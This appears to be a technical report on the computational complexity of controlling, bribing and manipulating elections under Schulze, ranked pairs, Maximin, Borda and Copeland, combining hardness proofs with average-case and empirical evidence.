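With n voters, a chair can choose among 2ⁿ sets of voters to delete and 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways to split the voters into two groups. For twenty voters, that is about a million sets and half a million splits, which a computer can check quickly. When the chair adds voters, only the pool of voters who could be added has to be small, and there can be any number of registered voters. Hemaspaandra and colleagues point this out for Schulze and ranked pairs, and the argument works for any rule whose winner is easy to compute.

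The earlier method for bribery under a constant budget, which treats the bribed voters as manipulators, is also fast when there are few voters to choose from. Constructive and destructive bribery are therefore fixed-parameter tractable in the number of voters under Schulze, as is destructive bribery under Copeland and Maximin.

### Few voters: hard to choose candidates

Even a few voters can rank thousands of candidates, which leaves a chair who chooses among the candidates with too many sets to try. Hardness proofs for this case have to encode a complicated graph in a fixed number of ballots. Chen and colleagues use vertex cover, which asks whether k nodes of a graph touch all its links. This problem is NP-complete even when every node has exactly three links. The links of such a graph can always be divided into four groups in which no two links share a node.

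Two ballots are enough for each group. Suppose a group contains link e between nodes 1 and 2, and link f between nodes 3 and 4. With one candidate for each node and each link, the ballots are:

- 1 > 2 > e > 3 > 4 > f > the others
- the others in reverse > 4 > 3 > f > 2 > 1 > e

Together they make nodes 1 and 2 beat e by 2 and nodes 3 and 4 beat f by 2, while all other preferences cancel. Eight ballots therefore describe the whole graph, whatever its size.

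With four more ballots we get the hitting set election again, because vertex cover is hitting set for sets of two elements. We put p first on one ballot of each pair and last on the other, and add:

- the links > p > the nodes
- the nodes in reverse > the links in reverse > p
- p > the nodes > the links
- the links in reverse > p > the nodes in reverse

Now every link beats p by 2, p beats every node by 2, and every node beats its own links by 2. The links are registered and the nodes are in the pool. Under Schulze, p can be a joint winner exactly when k nodes touch all the links, so adding candidates is NP-complete with twelve voters. The same twelve ballots work for Maximin, because p's worst margin is −2 and a link's worst margin falls from 0 to −2 only when the chair admits one of its nodes. For ranked pairs, we use the eight graph ballots and the last two ballots twice, which makes 22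 voters. These three versions do not come from a published paper.

Chen and colleagues' hardness proof for Maximin needs only ten voters. The table gives the numbers of voters for which they or Betzler and Uhlmann proved that making p win is NP-hard.

| Rule | Adding candidates | Deleting candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 10 | in P |
| Borda | 10 | 10 |
| Copeland, α = 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Copeland, α = 1 | 8 | 10 |
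| Copeland, 0 < α < 1 | 20 | 26 |

The smaller numbers for Copeland come from older work. Betzler and Uhlmann obtained them in 2009 for α = 0 and α = 1, and Chen and colleagues later covered the values in between. Adding two voters with opposite rankings never changes a margin, so each result also holds with any even number of additional voters. Preventing p from winning by adding or deleting candidates is in P for all three rules, whatever the number of voters.

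### Removing candidates in groups

Removing one candidate often means removing others too. If a hiring committee rejects an applicant for having too few publications, it also has to reject everyone with fewer. Chen and colleagues model this by giving each candidate a group of others who enter or leave with them, and they count adding or removing them all as a single change.

Making p win by deleting such groups is NP-hard even with one voter. Suppose the voter ranks some items first, then p, then one candidate for each of several sets of items. Deleting a set's candidate also deletes the items in that set. p wins only if every item is deleted, so the chair has to find k sets that together contain every item. The proof works for every rule that elects a candidate whom all voters rank first, including all five rules here.

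| Rule | Make p win: add groups | Make p win: delete groups | Stop p: add groups | Stop p: delete groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 6 | 1 | in P | 5 |
| Borda | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Copeland | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Each number is again a number of voters for which the problem is NP-hard. Preventing p from winning is easy when the chair adds or deletes candidates one at a time, but when candidates come in groups, it is easy only for adding candidates under Maximin. Under Borda and Copeland, the chair can no longer judge each candidate separately, because a group may contain both useful and harmful candidates.

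### One nominee from each party

Suppose the four candidates in the 34-voter election belong to three parties, {a}, {b} and {c, d}, and each party nominates one candidate. If c runs, b beats both opponents and wins under all five rules. If d runs, a beats d by 6, d beats b by 6 and b beats a by 2. Then a wins under Schulze, ranked pairs, Maximin and Borda, and all three nominees tie under Copeland.

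The Possible President problem, which Faliszewski and others introduced in 2016, is to decide whether the parties can choose their nominees so that a given party wins. The voters have already ranked all potential nominees. With t parties of at most s members each, there are at most sᵗ combinations of nominees, so the problem is in XP when t is the parameter, and FPT when both t and s are. Six parties have a million combinations if each has ten members, and 10¹² if each has a hundred.

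*Candidate nomination for Condorcet-consistent voting rules* and Cechlárová, Rothe and colleagues (2026) study the case where only the number of parties is small. In their results, p has to win alone under Copeland and Maximin but may share first place under Schulze.

### Why Maximin is easier than Copeland

To keep a rival's Maximin score low, one strong opponent is enough. The algorithm for Maximin uses this, counting scores in voters:

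1. Guess p's party's nominee p and a target score s.
2. For every other party, guess which party's nominee will hold its own nominee below s.
3. Delete everyone against whom p would get fewer than s votes. If p is the guessed opponent of a party, also delete that party's members who would get s or more votes against p.
4. Look for one remaining member of each party such that all the guesses in step 2 are right.

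If we draw an arrow to each party from the one that holds its nominee down, each party has only one incoming arrow, which makes step 4 fast. A party with no outgoing arrows restricts only the party that points to it, which keeps only the candidates who hold down at least one candidate of the party with no outgoing arrows. The algorithm removes such parties one at a time. It can merge any parties left in a cycle step by step, recording which candidates at the two ends are compatible. Step 2 requires at most (t − 1)ᵗ⁻¹ guesses, or 3,125 for six parties, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in t.

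Under Copeland every contest counts, so p's victory can depend on every pair of nominees at once. The proof of W[1]-hardness reduces from the problem of choosing one person from each of k groups so that all those chosen know one another. Each group becomes a party. Two people from different groups tie if they know each other, and otherwise the one from the earlier group wins. The other two parties are {p} and {p′}. Candidate p beats p′ and ties with every other nominee, which gives p αk + 1 points.

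If all k nominees know one another, each has α(k + 1) points, which is less than p's score when α is below 1. Otherwise, some nominee does not know a later one. The earliest such nominee beats at least one candidate and loses to none, so this nominee has at least αk + 1 points and p is not the sole winner. More elaborate proofs cover α = 1 and show that the problem remains W[1]-hard for any fixed number of voters that is at least four. Whether it is W[1]-hard for two or three voters is open.

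When the number of parties is unlimited, the two rules also differ in how many voters make the problem NP-complete. Under Maximin, it is in P for up to three voters and NP-complete for four or more. Under Copeland, it is NP-complete for two or more voters if α < 1, and for three or more if α = 1. All these hardness results hold even if no party has more than two members.

### Schulze with two or three voters

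With two voters, one candidate beats another only if both voters prefer it, so there are no majority cycles. Then p is a Schulze winner exactly when no nominee beats p. An algorithm can therefore delete every candidate who beats p and check that each party still has a candidate, which takes linear time.

With three voters the problem is NP-complete, even for parties of two, but Cechlárová and colleagues prove that it is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of parties. Every margin of victory is 1 or 3. If a candidate beats p by 3, all three voters agree, and no path from p to that candidate can have strength 3, so the algorithm deletes the candidate. No remaining candidate then has a path of strength 3 to p, and p wins exactly when p can reach every other nominee by a chain of victories.

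As with Maximin, one incoming arrow for each party is enough. The algorithm guesses a tree of parties with p's party at the root, then works up from the leaves. In each party, it keeps the members who beat at least one remaining candidate in every party directly below.

Suppose the parties are {p}, {a₁, a₂} and {b₁, b₂}, and the three ballots are:

- p > b₁ > a₂ > b₂ > a₁
- b₁ > a₂ > b₂ > p > a₁
- b₂ > b₁ > p > a₂ > a₁

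Both b₁ and b₂ beat p by two votes to one, so p has to reach party b through party a. The algorithm guesses this order. It keeps a₂, who beats b₂, and drops a₁, who beats neither member of party b. Since p beats a₂, nominating a₂ and b₂ makes p a joint winner. With k parties there are at most kᵏ trees to guess, and each takes about m² steps for m candidates.

### Schulze and ranked pairs with more voters

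With more voters, margins can be 0 or have more than two sizes, and p may have no path to a rival. Candidate p can then win only if that rival also has no path to p. This condition involves many pairs of nominees at once, as under Copeland.

Cechlárová and colleagues state that the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of parties for every even number of voters that is at least eight. Their proof also uses the problem of choosing one person from each group so that all the chosen people know one another. Each group is a party, and every two groups have a further party made up of the pairs of acquaintances between them. The nominees describe a solution if every nominated pair consists of the two people nominated by its groups.

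The printed proof has a gap. In the election it constructs, a person beats every pair that does not include that person. Such a victory gives another candidate a path to p, and p has no path back strong enough to offset it. With three groups, the person from group 3 always beats the pair from groups 1 and 2, so p loses even if all three people know one another.

The result itself holds, at least from fourteen voters on, by a repair that does not come from a published paper. The election has one more single-member party, {a}, and these margins:

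- p beats every pair, every pair beats a, and a beats p, all by 2
- a person beats a pair by 2 if the pair involves that person's group but not that person
- all other pairs of candidates tie

If a nominated pair does not match a nominated person, the person has a path of strength 2 to p through the pair and a. Nobody beats the person, so p loses. If all nominees match, no person has such a path, and p is a joint winner. Six ballots produce the margins in the first line, and eight produce those in the second. The eight ballots list each group's people next to the pairs that involve them, then list them again with the groups in reverse order, so the margins between different groups cancel.

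For ranked pairs, Cechlárová and colleagues write that the complexity of Possible President is still unknown, to the best of their knowledge. The same test for matching nominees shows that it is NP-complete and W[1]-hard in the number of parties, even with 48 voters and any fixed tie order. This argument is also unpublished. Instead of a, we use two single-member parties {y} and {z}:

- p beats y and every pair, every pair beats y, and z beats every person, all by 6
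- a person beats a pair that does not match, as defined above, by 6
- y beats z by 4, and z beats p by 2

If some nominees do not match, the rule first locks in a chain from z through a person and a pair to y. It then skips y over z and locks in z over p. If all nominees match, it locks in y over z, which places p above z and everyone else.

### When a party wins whatever the others do

The Necessary President problem asks whether a party has a candidate who wins regardless of whom the other parties nominate. For Schulze, it is again solvable in linear time with two voters. With three or more voters, it is coNP-complete, so deciding whether the other parties can prevent the victory is NP-complete.

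Borda is much easier here. Deciding whether a party can win is NP-hard even for parties of two, but *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (2026) shows that deciding whether it must win is in P. For each rival w from another party, the algorithm has every remaining party nominate the member who most helps w against p. Each nominee contributes separately to the difference between the scores of w and p, so the parties' choices are independent. If no rival can overtake p, then p always wins.

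In the example with parties {a}, {b} and {c, d}, let b be the rival of a. Nominating c helps b, because b beats c by 8 and a beats c by only 4. Nominating d would favor a, because d beats b by 6 and loses to a by 6. The algorithm therefore nominates c, and b overtakes a, so a is a possible president but not a necessary one.

### The five rules compared

The table covers attacks that aim to make p win. Adding, deleting and splitting voters are fixed-parameter tractable in the number of voters under all five rules. All problems of adding or deleting candidates are also fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates.

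| Rule | Small budget | Few voters, chair adds or deletes candidates | Few parties, one nominee each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | W[2]-hard for adding or deleting voters or candidates | NP-hard with 10 voters | in XP; whether p must win is in P |
| Copeland | W[2]-complete for adding or deleting candidates | NP-hard with 6 to 26 voters, depending on α and the attack | W[1]-hard from 4 voters on |
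| Maximin | W[2]-hard for adding candidates, W[1]-hard for adding or deleting voters, P for deleting candidates | adding NP-hard with 10 voters, deleting in P | FPT |
| Schulze | W[2]-hard for adding candidates and for adding or deleting voters | adding NP-hard with 12 voters (unpublished) | FPT for 3 voters; W[1]-hard for a larger fixed number (published for 8, repaired proof for 14) |
| Ranked pairs, fixed tie order | W[2]-hard for adding candidates (unpublished) | adding NP-hard with 22 voters (unpublished) | W[1]-hard with 48 voters (unpublished) |

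## How much protection a hardness result gives in practice

Ranked pairs resists nearly every attack in this report, yet a coalition facing four candidates can manipulate it by trying six ballots. A proof of NP-hardness protects a real election only under further assumptions:

- The attacker has to solve the problem in general, and not just for one election.
- Elections that are hard to attack actually occur.
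- The attacker needs an exact answer, such as the smallest possible number of bribes.
- The attacker knows how everyone else votes.

Parkes and Xia defend worst-case hardness as "better than no barrier". Gaspers and colleagues showed that Schulze lacks this barrier against manipulation by coalitions.

### One election instead of all elections

The calculation may be easy in a particular election because there are few candidates, which the exhaustive searches and integer programs in earlier sections exploit, or because the votes are single-peaked. Votes are single-peaked if the candidates can be placed on a line, from left to right, so that on either side of their favourite, each voter prefers closer candidates to more distant ones. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite is then the Condorcet winner, so a chair who adds or deletes voters only has to shift the median.

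*Possible Winners in Noisy Elections* (Wojtas, Magiera and colleagues, 2018) lists control by adding or deleting voters or candidates as solvable in polynomial time for Condorcet-consistent rules when votes are single-peaked. For Maximin, control by adding voters and control by deleting voters are both NP-complete in general. But real votes are only roughly single-peaked, and one voter who ranks both extremes above the centre breaks the pattern.

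### How often a coalition can succeed

Suppose 10,000 voters each choose a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely, a model called impartial culture. The margin between any two candidates is then a sum of 10,000 ones and minus ones, typically about 100 in size, the square root of the number of voters. Ten extra votes can rarely overcome such a margin, while a thousand nearly always can.

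Xia and Conitzer proved a theorem of this kind in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability* (2008). It covers the class of rules that Yang later used, which includes all five rules here. Under certain assumptions about the votes, a coalition of about nᵖ of the n voters can change the result with probability at most on the order of n^(p−½) if p is below ½, and almost certainly can if p is above ½. For example, with a million voters and p = ¼, the coalition has about 32 voters and the bound is about 3%, times some constant. A program that only compares the coalition's size with √n is therefore right about almost all elections, and the difficult cases involve coalitions of roughly √n voters.

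Xia (2022), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, determined, up to a constant factor, the probability that a coalition of any size B can change the outcome. Under all five rules, this probability grows like B/√n until B reaches about √n, where n is the number of voters. The result allows voters to follow different distributions, which an adversary may choose from a given set, as long as every ranking has a positive probability and some mixture of the distributions is uniform. If a second adversary may then alter a fixed share of the ballots, say 1%, the probability no longer shrinks as the electorate grows, because the altered ballots can create a near-tie.

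These theorems assume a fixed number of candidates, and Xia warns that the hidden constants may grow exponentially with that number. The hardness proofs need many candidates, and an election with a hundred candidates and a thousand voters may behave differently from what the theorems predict. The theorems also concern only whether an attack is possible, and a small coalition that could succeed would still have to find the right ballots.

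The results change if a coalition can be any size. For three candidates, with all combinations of ballot counts equally likely, Slinko's *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances* gives the limiting share of manipulable elections as 3/16 for Copeland and about ½ for Borda. Under impartial culture, this share approaches 1 for many rules, including Maximin. These figures depend so heavily on assumptions about how people vote that comparing rules requires real data.

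### Manipulation in real elections

Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, counts an election as manipulable if a group of voters of any size, who all prefer another candidate to the winner, could elect that candidate by voting insincerely. In the paper's model, a share θ of the voters cast the same ranking and the rest vote at random. As the electorate grows, manipulation is almost always possible if θ is below some threshold and almost never possible above it.

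With 60 voters and θ = 1/10, on average fifteen voters rank a > b > c and nine choose each of the other five rankings, so a beats both rivals 33 to 27. If the 27 voters who prefer b to a all vote b > c > a, then b beats c by 24, c beats a by 12 and a beats b by 6, so b wins under Schulze, ranked pairs and Maximin. With θ = 1/5, twenty voters rank a > b > c and eight choose each other ranking. If those who prefer b to a vote the same way, c beats a by 4 and a beats b by 12, so a still wins.

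The plan works under these three rules if more voters prefer b to a than prefer a to both b and c. These shares are (1 − θ)/2 and θ + (1 − θ)/3, so the plan works when θ < 1/7. Copeland ignores the size of a defeat, so with enough candidates the manipulators only need to make a lose to others by any margin, which they can do up to θ = ¼. Under Borda, they can put every other candidate between b and a, so their influence grows with the number of candidates m.

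| Rule | Threshold for θ | 3 candidates | 5 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulze, ranked pairs, Maximin | 1/7 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Copeland | ¼ from five candidates on | depends on ties | 25% | 25% |
| Borda | (m − 2)/(m + 1) | 25% | 50% | 73% |

A lower threshold is better because a smaller lead makes the winner safe. Durand tested this order on two collections of preferences with 3 to 11 candidates. One has 11,215 profiles derived from 2,243 sets of Netflix film ratings, with 1,000 to 91,880 voters each. The other has 10,044 profiles derived from 162 political elections, with 1,560 to 299,107 voters each. The profiles outnumber the data sets because random noise broke ties and completed partial rankings in several ways. With five or more candidates, the shares of manipulable profiles under Schulze, ranked pairs and Maximin differed by less than half a percentage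 point in both collections. Copeland was more manipulable than all three, and Borda became even more manipulable as the number of candidates grew.

The experiment also tests whether hard cases occur. Deciding whether a coalition can succeed is NP-complete for ranked pairs, Maximin and Borda, but of the five rules, Copeland had the most profiles that the programs left undecided, about 4% of those from political elections. For Schulze, ranked pairs and Maximin, a simple check almost predicts whether a coalition can succeed. No coalition can succeed if, for every pair of rivals d and e, more voters prefer the winner c to both than prefer d to c. Most profiles in the data that failed this check were manipulable. NP-hardness gave ranked pairs no visible protection against manipulation.

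This leaves the question open for a small coalition that has to count votes exactly, and for elections with far more than eleven candidates. A coalition of thousands would also have to coordinate its ballots, which is difficult for non-computational reasons.

Other experiments gave similar results. *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* (2010) tries two greedy methods, adapted from bin packing and multiprocessor scheduling, and finds an optimal manipulation in many elections. *Where Are the Hard Manipulation Problems?* (Walsh, 2011) concludes that Borda is usually fairly easy to manipulate. For control, the evidence comes from other rules. *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting* (Rothe and Schend, 2018) reports that programs could often solve NP-hard control problems on random elections, some generated under impartial culture and some with two dominant camps of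 voters. These three rules use no paths or cycles of victories, so the results are weak evidence about Schulze or ranked pairs.

### When an approximate answer is enough

A briber with money to spare does not need the cheapest bribe, and a coalition may be able to recruit a few more members. Under Borda, a greedy method succeeds with one manipulator more than the minimum. For all rules that award points by position, the algorithm in *A scheduling approach to coalitional manipulation* (Xia, Conitzer and Procaccia, 2010) needs at most m − 2 additional manipulators. Maximin also allows a good approximation, but ranked pairs does not unless P = NP, so the hardness of ranked pairs is more robust in this respect.

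Bui, Chavrimootoo and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating Electoral Control Problems*, make the same objection to treating NP-hardness as protection against control. They classify the standard control problems for plurality, approval voting and the bare Condorcet system, so their results do not directly cover the five rules here. Under approval voting, a fast algorithm can find voters to add or delete so that a chosen candidate wins, and the number of changes is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. But most of the other NP-hard problems they study have no fast approximation algorithm with any guarantee, unless P = NP.

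An approximation algorithm must return a successful attack whenever one exists. If it is NP-hard to decide whether an attack of any size can succeed, no such algorithm can run in polynomial time unless P = NP. This rules out approximation for every NP-complete problem of controlling an election by splitting it into two rounds, however the quality of a split is measured.

The same argument applies to the rules in this report, although this step is ours and not from a published paper. Deciding whether p can be made to win by adding any number of candidates is NP-complete for Schulze, ranked pairs, Borda, and Copeland with α strictly between 0 and 1. A chair who wants to add as few candidates as possible therefore cannot expect a fast approximation under these rules. Under Maximin, finding a set of added candidates that makes p win is easy. But the hardness proof encodes set cover as an election,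 so no fast algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor much smaller than the natural logarithm of the number of elements, unless P = NP.

This argument doesn't apply to deleting candidates or bribing voters, because deleting everyone except p, or bribing every voter, always works. How closely a fast algorithm can approximate the smallest such attack under Schulze or ranked pairs appears to be an open question.

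### Attackers who do not know the votes

Hardness proofs also apply to attackers who have less information. But a lack of information can also protect a rule that is easy to manipulate, and this protection does not depend on NP-hardness.

Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 neural networks, in 26 sizes, to cast one strategic vote. The experiments covered eight voting rules, including Borda and Maximin, and elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received the manipulator's preferences and one of six kinds of information about the electorate, such as all the margins, who beats whom, or only the sincere winners, and selected one of up to 720 ballots. They measured the manipulator's average benefit on at least 4,096 new elections per network and compared it with the benefit to an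 ideal manipulator who knows every vote.

Borda was highly manipulable, even when a network was given only who beats whom, and small networks could learn to manipulate it. Maximin was among the most resistant rules. When voters and candidates were points on a plane and voters preferred nearby candidates, even the best networks could not gain by manipulating Maximin. In two other models of the electorate, they gained only a little. Being given only the sincere winners was almost useless for manipulating Maximin, and sometimes harmful.

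With full information, the same greedy method finds a single voter's best ballot under Borda and Maximin, so computational complexity does not explain the difference between the two rules. Nanson's rule, which is not one of the five, is NP-hard for a single voter to manipulate, but the networks learned to manipulate it in two of the three models.

Holliday and colleagues did not test Schulze, ranked pairs or Copeland, but they found Split Cycle, a rule whose winners always include those of Schulze and ranked pairs, about as resistant to manipulation as Maximin. This only hints that Schulze and ranked pairs are similarly resistant, because Stable Voting, which also chooses among Split Cycle's winners, was noticeably easier to manipulate when the number of voters was even.

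### Counting the successful changes

An attacker needs one change that works. A forecaster who does not know who will vote needs to know how many of the possible changes would make p win. Wojtas and colleagues assume that some voters are certain to vote and that others may join them. Let P(i) be the probability that exactly i of the others turn out, and Q(i) the share of groups of i such voters with whom p wins. If all groups of the same size are equally likely, p wins with probability

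P(0)Q(0) + P(1)Q(1) + P(2)Q(2) + …

Computing Q(i) is the counting version of control by adding voters. Take the nine voters from the section on few candidates: four with a > b > c, three with b > c > a and two with c > a > b. Five more may turn out: three with b > a > c and two with c > b > a. If exactly two do, there are ten possible pairs. Under Borda, b wins alone with every pair. Under Maximin, b wins alone only with the two c > b > a voters. A chair who can choose which two voters to add can make b win under either rule, but a forecaster would put Q(2) at 100% under Borda and 10% under Maximin.

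For Maximin, counting the successful changes can be hard even where finding one is easy. Making p win by deleting candidates, and stopping p by adding or deleting them, are all in P. Wojtas and colleagues prove that the counting versions are #P-complete, which means that they are among the hardest counting problems whose individual solutions are easy to check. Each permitted set of new candidates either makes p win or stops p, so counting the sets that stop p also gives the number that make p win. Deciding whether any set makes p win is NP-complete, so counting the sets that stop p must be hard too.

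This gap concerns forecasts when the list of candidates is uncertain. For uncertain turnout under Maximin, even the yes/no problem is NP-complete. The argument about adding up the two counts also applies to Schulze and ranked pairs, so for both rules it is NP-hard to count the additions or deletions that make p win, or those that prevent p from winning. With single-peaked votes, counting takes polynomial time for Condorcet-consistent rules.

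In the 34-voter election, suppose that a is certain to run and that b, c and d each run with probability ½. Of the eight possible lists of candidates, a wins six under Schulze and Maximin but five under ranked pairs, which elects b when everyone runs. With thirty uncertain candidates there would be about a billion lists. If a small error is acceptable, a forecaster can estimate a candidate's probability of winning by drawing 10,000 lists at random and computing the winner of each. The standard error is at most half a percentage point. Exact counting matters mainly when the probability is so small that a sample would miss it.

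### Attacks on Schulze and ranked pairs that lack average-case evidence

In 2012, Parkes and Xia wrote that no average-case analysis was available for control or bribery. Xia has since extended the bounds for coalitions to cover adding, deleting and bribing voters, but not attacks that change the list of candidates.

| Attack on Schulze or ranked pairs | Probability that it can succeed with random votes | Experiments |
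|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | known up to a constant factor | film ratings and political elections |
| Adding, deleting or bribing voters | known up to a constant factor | apparently none |
| Replacing or splitting voters | apparently unknown | apparently none |
| Adding, deleting, replacing or splitting candidates | apparently unknown | apparently none |

The square-root argument does not extend to changes in the set of candidates. If we replace each ballot in the 34-voter election with a thousand copies, a small group of voters can no longer change the result, but deleting d still makes b the Schulze winner.

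Durand notes that Condorcet winners are extremely frequent in real data, which is some indirect evidence about how much protection hardness gives. A chair who changes only the list of candidates cannot stop a Condorcet winner without deleting them or adding a candidate who at least ties with them head to head. To make another candidate p win by deletion alone, the chair has to delete the Condorcet winner. If the head-to-head results contain no ties or cycles, the chair has to delete exactly the candidates who beat p, so it is enough to count them. Computationally hard cases of deletion therefore require ties or majority cycles.
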